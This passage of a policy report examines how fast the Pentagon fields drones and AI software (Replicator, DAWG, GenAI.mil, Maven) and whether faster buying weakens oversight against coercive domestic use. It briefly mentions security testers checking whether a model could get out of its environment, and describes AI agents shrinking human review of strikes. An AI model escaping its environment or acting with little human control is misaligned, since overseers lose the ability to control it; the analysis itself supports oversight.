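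DIU can shorten this part of the path when it has its own money to cover the gap, as it did on a small scale for Harmonious Rook. Congress made a much larger attempt in 2024, when it added $589 million. The department also held back some of DIU's money from the 2025 reconciliation law to spend in fiscal year 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding* (2026). Such money can pay for early production while a service waits for its own budget, but it can't support a large fleet for long. DIU also depended on its partners for more than 90 percent of its prototype funding through 2023.

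For weapons, officials often switch from other transactions to standard contracts after the prototype. Of the 18 efforts in GAO's study of other transactions, 10 had done so or planned to. Only two planned to use the right to award production without a new competition, and four hadn't settled on a plan or had ended. Some officials wanted the cost controls of a standard contract, and others needed more development before production. Army officials on some efforts had wanted to use other transactions for production, but their leaders told them the programs were too expensive for that. Switching to a standard contract lengthened one effort's schedule by as much as three months.

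The remaining two efforts avoided a separate production stage. The Space Development Agency buys satellites in successive batches, each under new prototype agreements, and planned to have more than 100 in orbit by 2026. This approach comes closest to fielding a system under prototype agreements alone. But GAO has warned that the agency may invest in new batches before the earlier ones have delivered what it promised.

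An Army air-defense vehicle gives a better idea of how long ordinary units wait. The Army started the program in 2018 to meet an urgent need and signed three prototype agreements over the next year or so, which contracting officials said helped it move faster. The first vehicles reached the forces in 2021, and three years is quick for a weapon of this kind. A full battalion didn't have them until fiscal year 2024, about twice as long after the start. The program also had strong support from senior Army leaders, so the agreements were not the only reason for its speed.

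No type of contract can make an immature technology work. In 2019 the Army used an other-transaction agreement to develop a longer-range howitzer, but the gun couldn't withstand repeated firing, and the Army canceled the effort in 2023. The IVAS headset didn't meet soldiers' needs despite a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, which the Army later reduced.

The department may also have too few experienced agreements officers to use the method much more widely. These officers negotiate and sign the deals, and they have to decide for themselves which protections the government needs. One part of the department told GAO that it had turned down requests for production agreements because it didn't have enough experienced officers.

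How much a faster award shortens the time buffer depends on what the government is buying. A force of armed robots would still need factories, trained units and several years of funding after the first agreement. A tool that searches commercial data could be in use before its prototype period ends, as Harmonious Rook was, so saving a few months on the award could shorten the buffer by the same amount.

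## Whether Replicator and its successors fielded drones quickly

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced that the US military would field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. She named the initiative Replicator, and the Defense Innovation Unit coordinated it. The first deliveries came about nine months later, which is very fast for the Pentagon. But when the deadline arrived in August 2025, the only public figure for deliveries was "hundreds".

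Hicks wanted the drones to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. They were to work in the air, on land and at sea, and to be "attritable". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that attritable systems are fairly cheap ones that the military is more willing to lose.

### How Replicator worked

As Hicks and Sherman describe it, Replicator was a push from senior leaders for drones that the services were already developing or planning to buy. Hicks didn't create a new office or budget program for it. In June 2023, her innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that senior leaders concentrate on delivering one capability quickly, to show a cynical bureaucracy that it could be done. They chose drones because Indo-Pacific Command wanted them and the services had neglected them for years.

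The services themselves nominated and bought the systems. Officials normally take one to two years to confirm a command's need and choose equipment to meet it, because each office waits for the previous one to sign off. Replicator's staff instead settled both matters on one secure call with the command, the Joint Staff and the service. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after she announced Replicator.

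No single Pentagon office can approve everything a program needs, though many can block it. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces, therefore met with the main officials every quarter to settle disputes. Doug Beck, DIU's director, ran a lower-level meeting every month, and smaller teams met weekly or daily.

Money was harder to arrange, because the request for fiscal year 2024 had already gone to Congress. Hicks planned to spend about $500 million a year for two years. For the first year she relied on existing budget lines and on reprogramming, which means moving money from one approved purpose to another and requires permission from Congress above a certain amount. In February 2024 the department offered money from accounts that were being spent slowly. Senate appropriators canceled that funding and put it into the year's defense spending law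 for Replicator, so the department did not have to wait for four committees to review the transfer, but the law still came six months late. For fiscal year 2025, Replicator's money was in the regular request, but Congress passed no regular defense spending law.

The second group of systems, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024, included software and communications links to let different kinds of drones work together under attack. By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them nontraditional contractors.

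| Date | What happened | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Hicks announces Replicator | |
| December 2023 | She approves the first group of systems | Under 4 months |
| March 2024 | Congress passes the fiscal year 2024 money | 7 months |
| Around May 2024 | The first systems reach the forces | 9 months |
| By early August 2024 | The first units have finished training on them | 11 months |
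| June 2025 | "Hundreds" delivered, according to a former program head | 22 months |
| August 2025 | Deadline for several thousand | 24 months |

### What had arrived by the deadline

The figure of "hundreds" comes from T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase of Replicator at DIU and left in June 2025. He gave it that August at an event held by Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank. He said thousands more drones were on contract and still in production. Defense officials wouldn't confirm his account, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. The exact number is classified, and the Pentagon didn't answer when The Washington Times (2025) asked for the total value of the contracts.

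On a generous reading, Replicator had delivered 900 drones when Allen left, less than half its goal of 2,000. It had two more months, and deliveries could have risen quickly because thousands of drones were on order. But if the Pentagon had met such a public goal, it would probably have said so, at least in general terms. Hicks and Sherman suggest that it may have met the goal since then.

The public record also doesn't show what most of the drones were. According to the Belfer Center study, Allen was talking about Switchblades, which are small flying munitions that a soldier launches from a tube. Switchblades were in production before Replicator began. Delivering hundreds of them shows that the Pentagon can quickly buy more of an existing weapon, as it did with the armored trucks in Iraq, but shows much less about how fast it can field a new one.

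### Competing accounts of what went wrong

Hicks and Sherman helped run Replicator, so they are the best source on how it chose its systems and found funding. They are less useful on its results, because they left the Pentagon in January 2025 and have reputations to protect. They believed Replicator was on track when they left, but they write that they can't say whether industry delivered enough by the deadline.

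The Wall Street Journal gave a much harsher account, which Responsible Statecraft and Asia Times summarize. It reported that some drones were unreliable, and that others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones.

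Hicks said in 2024 that Replicator was not buying things before their designs were finished. Her account and the Journal's could both be partly right, because a portfolio could include finished Switchblades alongside drones still in early development. The Journal's reporting is good evidence that the problems were real, but outsiders can't tell what share of the drones had them because the list of systems is classified.

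The two accounts are fairly consistent on software. By Hicks and Sherman's dates, the group of systems that emphasized coordination software won approval about six months after the first group. That left little more than a year to make drones from different companies work together, which is much harder than buying them.

The Belfer Center's September 2025 study is based on 29 interviews with people in Congress, the military, industry and universities. It credits Replicator's progress to close attention from senior leaders, simpler requirements, a narrow focus, flexible budgeting and contracting, and greater tolerance for risk. It also lists four obstacles: moving money between accounts, resistance from the services, maintaining the hardware and software, and access to test ranges and simulators. The study was written to advise DIU, and one of its three authors had worked for DIU's deputy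 director, so its criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise. The interviews can identify causes of delay, but they can't show how many months each one added.

Some people who spoke to The Washington Times blamed infighting within the Pentagon. Some defense executives also thought DIU favored Silicon Valley start-ups over established contractors.

In a report that DefenseScoop quotes, the Congressional Research Service said some members of Congress had found it hard to get information about Replicator. It warned that this could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analyzed the costs and capabilities. These concerns are about oversight and don't show that the drones failed.

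Hicks and Sherman say the secrecy was meant to keep China from learning which drones were coming. DIU's deputy gave Congress several dozen briefings. Still, Replicator is discouraging for anyone counting on outsiders to notice a new military capability in time. It was one of the most widely reported Pentagon programs of its time, but more than a year after the deadline the public still doesn't know how many drones it delivered.

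### From Replicator to DAWG

In the second half of 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's drones from DIU to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. A separate task force took over Replicator's second phase, which focused on shooting down drones. The Pentagon told The Washington Times that Replicator had been one of many attempts to bypass the normal buying system, and that Hegseth's overhaul would make such workarounds unnecessary. Two former officials replied that the new organization risked running into the same problems.

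DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. That is more than it requested for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief. The comparison with 2026 exaggerates the growth somewhat, because DAWG was also using money from the 2025 reconciliation law, as its director, Steven Marks, told a Senate committee (Marks 2026). Hicks and Sherman estimate that this law put $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of drones Replicator was buying, though not all of it went to DAWG.

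Only $1 billion of the 2027 request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 percent, depended on Congress passing a new reconciliation bill. The Defense One commentary *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) gives a practical reason for using reconciliation. DAWG didn't have enough contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to commit $54 billion in a year, and reconciliation would give it up to five years.

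By late November, a $350 billion reconciliation bill looked very unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). On 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass one (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

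Senate appropriators have proposed a much smaller sum through the regular budget. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG's work, spread across the services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion already in the regular request, the total would be about $4 billion, which is about 7 percent of what the administration wanted but nearly 18 times DAWG's regular budget for 2026. The committee argues that drones and other priorities need steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash" won't be enough. The bill isn't law, and under the stopgap that runs to 11 December, DAWG's regular funding would normally stay near the 2026 level.

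*Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials said in June they would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if reconciliation failed. But those weapons have supporters in Congress, which would have to approve any large shift in funding.

Marks told an industry conference later in the year that he didn't know how much of the money would come. He worried that DAWG would lose momentum if it got nothing, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*.

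### A command by October 2027

While Congress argued about the money, the Pentagon kept changing who was in charge of drones. On 29 June 2026, Hegseth signed a memo creating a single manager for nearly all of the military's smaller drones and its defenses against such drones, according to *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* in Inside Unmanned Systems. DAWG keeps its staff but now also answers to the manager's office, which can set common technical standards and stop the fielding of any system that isn't ready for production. As of early August, nobody had been named to run the office.

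Hegseth went further three months later, announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, and each service would set up its own branch to work with it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

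Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that says the Autonomous Warfare Command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also tells the team to discuss the command's proposed buying powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January.

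For a headquarters, initial operational capability roughly means that the staff can start doing their job. The Pentagon could therefore meet the October 2027 date even if no unit had more drones than before.

The command also needs a law, because only Congress can authorize such a command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defense authorization bill that would direct the Pentagon to consider a robotics command. A four-star general would lead it, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). The bill would permit the command without requiring it, and the Air & Space Forces Association has objected that a separate command would complicate the development and use of drones. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the November memo. But he can't delegate money that Congress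 hasn't approved, and the command's start-up funds were supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

If the command opens on time, responsibility for Replicator's drones will have moved from DIU to DAWG, then partly to the new drone manager, and then to the command in about four years. A single headquarters might end the disputes between the services that slowed Replicator down, but each move takes time from the people responsible for delivering drones.

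### LUCAS and Drone Dominance

Two other efforts suggest that the Pentagon can move faster when it wants something simple. LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone that flies into its target and explodes. It resembles Iran's Shahed drone and costs about $35,000. The Pentagon showed it publicly in July 2025, and by 23 November Central Command had a squadron of them at a base in the Middle East. American forces first used them in combat at the end of February 2026, in the campaign against Iran.

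LUCAS went from public display to a deployed squadron in about four months, while Replicator took nine months from its announcement to its first delivery. The comparison favors LUCAS because its maker had been working on the design before July 2025, while Replicator's nine months began before Hicks had chosen any systems. A squadron also has far fewer than several thousand drones. LUCAS is good evidence that a command with an urgent need can get a simple weapon quickly, but it provides little evidence about mass production.

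Drone Dominance aims for mass production. It grew out of a memo of 10 July 2025, in which Hegseth committed the department to building up American drone manufacturing and arming combat units with low-cost drones. By November, Newsmax (2025) was reporting a drive to buy 30,000 of them. The Pentagon then set out a plan to spend about $1 billion over four rounds of competition. It wanted 30,000 small attack drones from the first round at about $5,000 each, and 150,000 from the last at about $2,300 each. Military operators would fly the competing drones, and companies that did well would get orders.

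This design avoids some of Replicator's reported mistakes. A company has to bring a working drone, so officials can't select one that exists only as a concept, and the price target rules out drones that are too expensive to buy in bulk. The design doesn't solve the problem of coordinating the drones. The Army has even larger ambitions. Its secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said in November 2025 that it wanted to buy at least a million drones within two to three years.

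These figures are targets, like Replicator's "multiple thousands". If the Pentagon received even the first 30,000 drones on schedule, Drone Dominance would, in about a year, have delivered many times as many as Replicator did. The drones would be much simpler, though, and units would still need people who can fly them.

### Drones that need pilots and drones that don't

A person steers a remotely piloted drone, usually by watching video from its camera, and decides whether to strike. An autonomous drone does at least some of this itself. It might only fly to a point a person has chosen, or it might also search for a target, pick one and attack. The Pentagon often uses "autonomous" loosely. For example, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that Southern Command's autonomous warfare command will use "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned platforms".

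Whether drones need pilots matters a great deal for coercion. Suppose a government wants to use 1,000 armed drones against its own citizens. If each drone needs a pilot, the government has to find 1,000 willing pilots, plus mechanics and commanders. If one person can supervise 50 drones, it needs only 20 supervisors. If the drones can choose their own targets, it may need hardly anyone apart from the mechanics and whoever gives the order. So buying piloted drones quickly gives a leader more firepower, but many people could still refuse to take part.

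By this measure, the drones that arrived quickly are mostly less worrying. A soldier launches a Switchblade and watches its video feed. Small Drone Dominance drones typically have a pilot. LUCAS can fly to its target without a pilot, but people still choose the target, load the coordinates and launch it. One-way attack drones are also poorly suited to policing because they can't make arrests or guard a street, although a government willing to kill people could still use them to terrorize a city.

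Marks's account suggests that the military still depends heavily on skilled operators. A special forces group in Alabama told him it was using six to eight drone systems in one exercise, each requiring different skills. He wants to cut that to one or two. Common controls and training would make it easier to use drones in large numbers, and easier for a few people to control many of them.

Marks says all of DAWG's systems are classified, which leaves a large gap in this evidence. DAWG's work includes software for coordinating swarms, reportedly the most troublesome part of Replicator. The military could have made much more progress on this software than anyone has announced.

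The time buffer therefore depends more on when coordination software works reliably than on when the drones arrive. Replicator suggests that the software takes longer, which gives courts and legislatures some extra time, but that time could end abruptly. Buying 100,000 drones takes factories, money and years, and outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing. Once the military owns the drones, new software could reduce the number of people needed to use them without another large purchase. According to Defense One, DAWG wants software that it can install on any cheap drone, and the Pentagon has already chosen Shield AI to put its Hivemind software, which pilots aircraft without a human, into LUCAS.

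## How quickly software and AI models reach military users

Software needs no factory and is almost as easy to send to a million people as to ten, so it should reach military users much sooner than drones do, and sometimes it does. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, had more than a million users two months after it opened. But ChatGPT was added to the platform almost seven months after OpenAI announced it would join, although civilians had been using ChatGPT for years.

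### The software pathway

The Defense Department's older acquisition rules treated software much like hardware, with a long list of specifications at the start and a large delivery at the end. In 2020, the department created the software acquisition pathway, which instead has a planning phase and an execution phase.

During planning, the organization that will use the software writes a short statement of what it needs, and the program office works out how to build, test and pay for it. The two then sign a user agreement, in which the organization promises to provide people to try early versions and help decide what the developers should work on next. Without this promise, a busy unit may stop sending people.

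In the execution phase, developers first build a minimum viable product, which has just enough features for users to try it and give feedback. They then improve it until it is good enough for real operations. Under the department's 2020 instruction for the pathway, a program must reach that point within one year of first committing development money, then release a new version at least once a year. Many teams aim to release one every few weeks. At least once a year, users also judge whether the software has been worth its cost.

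Hegseth's order of 6 March 2025, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*, made the software acquisition pathway the preferred one, but it has changed little in the costliest weapon programs. In GAO's July 2026 assessment, three of these programs reported using the pathway, up from none a year earlier. One of the three, the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle, uses it only for additional features, while contractors write the vehicle's built-in software under middle-tier rules. GAO's sample leaves out most small software projects, so it can't be used to measure how widely the department has adopted the pathway.

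Another 48 programs told GAO they used modern software methods on other pathways, but many lacked important parts of those methods. Fewer than half had a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together every day. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended software factories in 2018. Most programs collected feedback from users, but few had signed agreements with them. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber describes its software development as "agile", meaning it proceeds in short cycles. In January 2026, the program reported meeting no more than a quarter of its current software requirements.

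The department's own rules contribute to the delays. Programs outside the software pathway generally follow requirements processes that don't fit short development cycles, so officials may struggle to oversee software that is delivered in increments. GAO has recommended changing those processes, but the department hasn't yet done so.

### Permission to run

Finished software still needs an authority to operate, which means a senior official accepts in writing the risk of running it on a particular network. Before signing, the official normally wants a description of the system and its data, evidence that it has the required security controls, test results, and a plan for fixing the weaknesses testers found.

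Security approval often takes longer than awarding the contract. Officials can sign a contract based on a proposal, but security staff have to examine the actual system in the place where it will run. The official who grants security approval also has little reason to hurry, because people will remember a security breach much longer than a month's delay. A significant change to the software can restart part of the review. A program that delivers once every five years can tolerate this, but a team that finishes an update every month could end up with a permanent backlog.

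AI models require some additional work, and Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes what happens before one joins GenAI.mil. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. Staff must find computing power, track users and their different security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask for. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get into the environment or the model could get out. A former defense official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous".

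Reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's security review instead of repeating it, can shorten the wait. If the Air Force has already tested a product, for example, the Army could rely on the results. Reciprocity has been the department's policy for years, but officials who rely on someone else's review still answer for the risk, so asking for a new one is safer for them.

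The Pentagon's chief information officer endorsed continuous authorization in February 2022. It lets a team release new versions of its system without a full approval each time if the team monitors the system constantly, defends it actively and builds it with approved tools.

The chief information officer's staff began two broader changes in 2025. The Software Fast Track, announced that spring, relies on lists of a product's components and on assessments by outside firms. In September, the staff announced a new approach to managing cyber risk that is supposed to replace periodic paperwork with automated checks and constant monitoring.

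Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells its AI office to obtain "rapid ATO reciprocity" for leaders who are moving fast (ATO is the authority to operate). The department also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Much of the approval process is department policy, which the board could change. But the memo sets no deadline for security approvals, so it is hard to judge whether they are getting faster.

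A review can be slow without being thorough. Only four of 19 middle-tier programs told GAO they had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before leaving the pathway. GAO also notes that programs can fix weaknesses more easily, and with less risk to their schedules, if they find them early. Waiving checks could therefore just postpone the delay until a problem turns up in use.

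### The growth of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one tool, Google's Gemini. People who logged on to military computers that day saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers.

The platform grew very quickly anyway. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in June that people hadn't known where to go for AI or what they could use it for, and that the rules had been unclear, "so we just blew through that". The Department of War's press release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported the first milestone, and officials gave the later figures.

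| Date | Official figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | About 80,000 people using generative AI | DefenseScoop |
| 9 February 2026 | Over 1 million users of the platform | Department of War |
| 14 May 2026 | Over 1.2 million | Stanley |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million, with about 500,000 using it heavily | Harper |
| Late September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week | Graham |

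The last two figures conflict, because the platform can't have had more users in one week than in its whole existence. The lower total may have been out of date, since ChatGPT and Grok had been added three weeks earlier, or the officials may have counted users differently.

The estimate of 500,000 heavy users is more informative than either total. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said these people seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day". They make up about a sixth of the department's three million people. When Michael claimed in June that 1.5 million people used AI every day, he was probably counting everyone who had tried the platform. Still, reaching half a million regular users in under ten months is very fast for an organization of this size.

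The time-buffer formula counts from an earlier point, when the capability first exists. Companies had offered chatbots to the public since late 2022, so by that measure the Pentagon took about three years to give its whole workforce an approved one. Some staff had used models built by the Air Force's research laboratory and others, but Mazol described those as "homebrew".

### The wait for ChatGPT

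OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the agreement to join the platform on 9 February. Work began that month on a version for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. On 16 June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the company expected to be ready in about three weeks. The new version, ChatGPT Mil, opened on 31 August. Grok joined the same day, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

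| Starting point | Date | Time until ChatGPT was available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first prototype agreement with the Pentagon's AI office | June 2025 | Over 14 months |
| GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | 9 December 2025 | 265 days |
| OpenAI's agreement to join GenAI.mil | 9 February 2026 | 203 days |
| Date OpenAI expected | Early July 2026 | About eight weeks |

The 203 days are the best measure of this lag because the 2025 agreement paid for a broader set of experiments. They are about four and a half times the 45 days that Stanley's office now needs, at its fastest, to award a prototype agreement. Even if contracting had taken no time, users would have waited from February to the end of August.

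The 203 days include both security approval and the engineering work on a separate version of ChatGPT, and neither the company nor the Pentagon has said how long each took. The missed July date suggests that the last steps are hard to predict even for people close to the work.

Grok took even longer. Pentagon officials signed an agreement to add it around the time GenAI.mil opened, and it became available more than eight months later. Both products are chatbots for sensitive unclassified material, so these waits may not be typical of secret networks, where the checks are likely to be stricter.

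### The 30-day target for new models

The January strategy sets a much faster pace. It requires the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be available "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a main criterion for future model purchases. Because the deadline runs from a model's public release rather than the signing of an agreement, ChatGPT's 203 days weren't strictly a violation.

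They do show how far the department was from that pace with a new supplier. A model that OpenAI released on the day of the agreement would have been 203 days old when troops got it, nearly seven times the target. OpenAI might have switched to a newer model during the work, which would have made the gap much smaller. The Department of War did not name the model when it announced ChatGPT Mil, so outsiders can't calculate its age.

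The target is more realistic for updates than for new suppliers. Once security staff have approved an environment for ChatGPT, replacing the model inside it should take much less work than building the environment. A list of when each model became public and when troops could first use it would show whether the department is meeting its target.

The strategy's other deadlines are also short. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name someone to lead AI adoption. Military users were to demonstrate a first version of each of the seven lead projects within six months, by 9 July. According to Air University, Hegseth also gave his AI office 30 days in a January 2026 speech to define measures of "deployment velocity", and said these would become benchmarks for programs across the department.

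Stanley told Congress that the office had launched all seven projects by May, although launching a project is much easier than getting a unit to rely on it. The memo describes GenAI.mil as a way to provide leading models "at all classification levels", but in late September Mazol still described the secret and top-secret networks as the next step.

### Office work

GenAI.mil is mainly for office work, such as summarizing policy, drafting contract documents and planning logistics. Officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they don't want to use the platform's models for combat. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a good connection and a lot of computing power.

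The platform's users can also make their own tools. By April they had created 100,000 agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps for them. Stanley put the number at over 60,000 in May, perhaps because he counted only agents in use. By either count, users made tens of thousands of tools within about five months without a separate purchase for each. A congressional committee that follows the budget would learn about GenAI.mil but have little chance of learning what each agent does.

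Most of these agents are probably harmless. Stanley mentions some that search federal law and others that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. But office work matters for coercion too, because a government that wants to process thousands of detention orders normally needs many clerks, who can refuse or talk to a reporter.

### Intelligence and targeting

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, troop records, supply data and other information for commanders. Stanley traces it to a "seven-year journey" that began with Project Maven in 2017, so it took about as long to develop as some weapons.

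Much of that effort focused on how people work. AI could pick out threats in drone video, but analysts still had to prepare slides and move between eight disconnected screens, so the team built tools around the decisions analysts had to make.

Once the platform was useful, it spread much faster. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the campaign against Iran had begun. The Pentagon's AI chief said the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

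The Marine Corps opened Maven Smart System accounts to authorized personnel at every level of the commands it listed, starting on 1 October. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps told each command to choose someone to lead the work and would publish an updated implementation plan separately. Access to the software doesn't mean that a marine's unit has changed how it plans or fights.

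Maven also reversed the usual order of a Pentagon program. It already had tens of thousands of users when Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered the department in March 2026 to make it a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is an established program with a regular place in the budget. Because this formal process came after Maven was in use at scale, it couldn't have delayed that use. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding" and let the department integrate Maven more widely, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The department had funded Maven partly through a contract with Palantir, whose ceiling it raised to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025.

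The evidence of Maven's speed in combat comes from the officials responsible for it. Stanley said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He also told Congress that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but said in the same testimony that coordinating targeting still took hours. The seconds probably refer to one step, such as matching an image to other data, rather than the whole process from finding a target to hitting it. These figures don't measure how often the right targets were chosen.

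Mazol said the Pentagon was also giving Maven to the National Guard Bureau. The Guard responds to disasters and sometimes to unrest inside the United States, so it could use the same accounts to track protesters if it were given the data and the law or a commander allowed it.

### Control of weapons

AI that controls weapons seems to be reaching users more slowly, although secrecy makes it hard to be sure. Swarm Forge, one of the strategy's seven lead projects, involves partly autonomous swarms. Four months after the strategy came out, Stanley said his office was testing it with DAWG and the Drone Dominance team. That is quick, but testing is still far from having 100,000 users.

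Weapons software faces problems that office software doesn't. An error in a drone swarm can kill the people who launched it, a far more serious result than the time lost to a chatbot's mistake in a travel form. The software also has to keep working when an enemy is trying to deceive it. It must run on or near the drone, often without a reliable connection, so a large commercial model in a distant data center is of limited use.

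However, the boundary between targeting support and weapons control may become less clear. Another lead project, Agent Network, covers AI agents for planning and decisions, up to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If software finds a target, chooses a weapon and asks an officer to approve the strike within a few seconds, the officer is still formally in control but has little time to think. The military could reach that point by adding features to Maven, without announcing an autonomous weapon.

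### What an update can and cannot change

If software could always reach the forces in weeks, slow procurement would offer almost no protection against its misuse. This is already partly true for equipment the forces own. In the campaign against Iran, Maven's staff met regional commanders' requests for new commercial data in under 24 hours. This gave the platform new capabilities without anyone having to write a requirement or wait for a budget.

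The Pentagon's January strategy tells program managers to insist on modular designs with documented connections between the parts, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. Such designs should make weapons cheaper to improve and reduce dependence on any one supplier. They would also make it easier to install software that gives a drone more freedom to choose its targets.

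A software update can't give a drone a longer range or a better camera, and a small processor may not be able to run a large model. Updates also depend on things that take much longer to deliver than software, including computing power. Mazol said the military can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data, and he called secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centers under a program called AI Arsenal. New infrastructure usually takes three to five years, so Stanley wants to use industry's existing capacity in the meantime. In September he said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity".

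The department has also been slow to share data. In May 2021 it ordered its services and agencies to keep catalogs of their data so that others could find and use it. In January 2026 Hegseth was still telling them to hand over their current catalogs within 30 days. He also required anyone who refused the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal within a week, which suggests that refusals had been common enough to be a problem.

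Training has not kept up with access. By May, GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users, but the department had trained just over 30,000 people to use it, about one for every 40 users. The platform still grew because people can learn to use a chatbot by trying it. A lack of training would be a much bigger obstacle for software that directs weapons, because a unit has to know when to distrust it.

The obstacles may also be weaker for coercion than for war. An army fighting a capable enemy needs software that works under attack and rarely hits its own side. A government that wants to frighten its critics might accept a list with many wrong names, since arresting some innocent people could frighten everyone else. It might therefore skip much of the testing and training that slow a responsible military.

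Most of these delays also happen only once for each platform. Maven took seven years to develop, but adding the next data source took less than a day. OpenAI took 203 days to get onto GenAI.mil, but its next model should take much less time. Slow procurement protects people mainly while the government is still building the network, collecting the data and training the first users.

Suppose again that the institutions that check the government, such as courts and legislatures, need two years to notice a new capability and three to respond. The buffer is roughly the time the capability takes to spread through the military minus those five years. Chatbots in general took about three years to reach the whole military workforce, so their buffer is minus two years. For a new capability that takes about seven months to spread, as ChatGPT did after its agreement, the buffer is about minus four years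 and five months. If the department met its 30-day target, the buffer would be about minus four years and 11 months. That six-month difference matters to a commander who wants the latest model, but it would make almost no difference to a court or legislature that needs five years to notice and respond.

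## Whether faster buying weakens oversight

Faster buying doesn't have to weaken oversight if reforms reduce the time Pentagon programs spend waiting without reducing how closely they are examined, but so far the reforms have cut some of both. New programs waited four months for Congress to fund fiscal year 2026, and nobody learned anything about their purpose from the delay. Congress can learn a good deal from a test report or a line in the budget, sometimes in less than four months.

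### What each check could reveal

The usual checks on weapons buying were designed to prevent waste, fraud and bad equipment, not to catch a government preparing to use AI against its own citizens. Some of them could still give a warning.

| Check | What it might reveal about coercive use | What happens on the faster routes |
|---|---|---|
| Line-item budgets | A program's name, purpose and cost, before the money is spent | Lump sums and flexible funds hide the detail |
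| Notices to Congress | That a large agreement exists | Many agreements are too small to need one |
| Independent testing | What a system can do and how many people it needs | Testing continues, with fewer independent overseers |
| Competition and protests | The terms of a deal, if a losing company challenges it | Competition mostly remains, but protest rights are uncertain |
| Cost and pricing data | Quantities and unusual orders | Often missing under other-transaction agreements |
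| Legal review | Whether lawyers consider a weapon lawful | It remains for weapons, but the opinions are usually private |

The earliest warning of a purchase is its line in the budget. Ordinary spending laws fund named programs, so staff on four committees would see a line for crowd-control drones months before anyone signed a contract. Reconciliation money comes in larger sums, so the Pentagon could buy the same drones from a general fund for autonomy, without a separate budget line. Almost all of DAWG's 2027 request was for reconciliation money.

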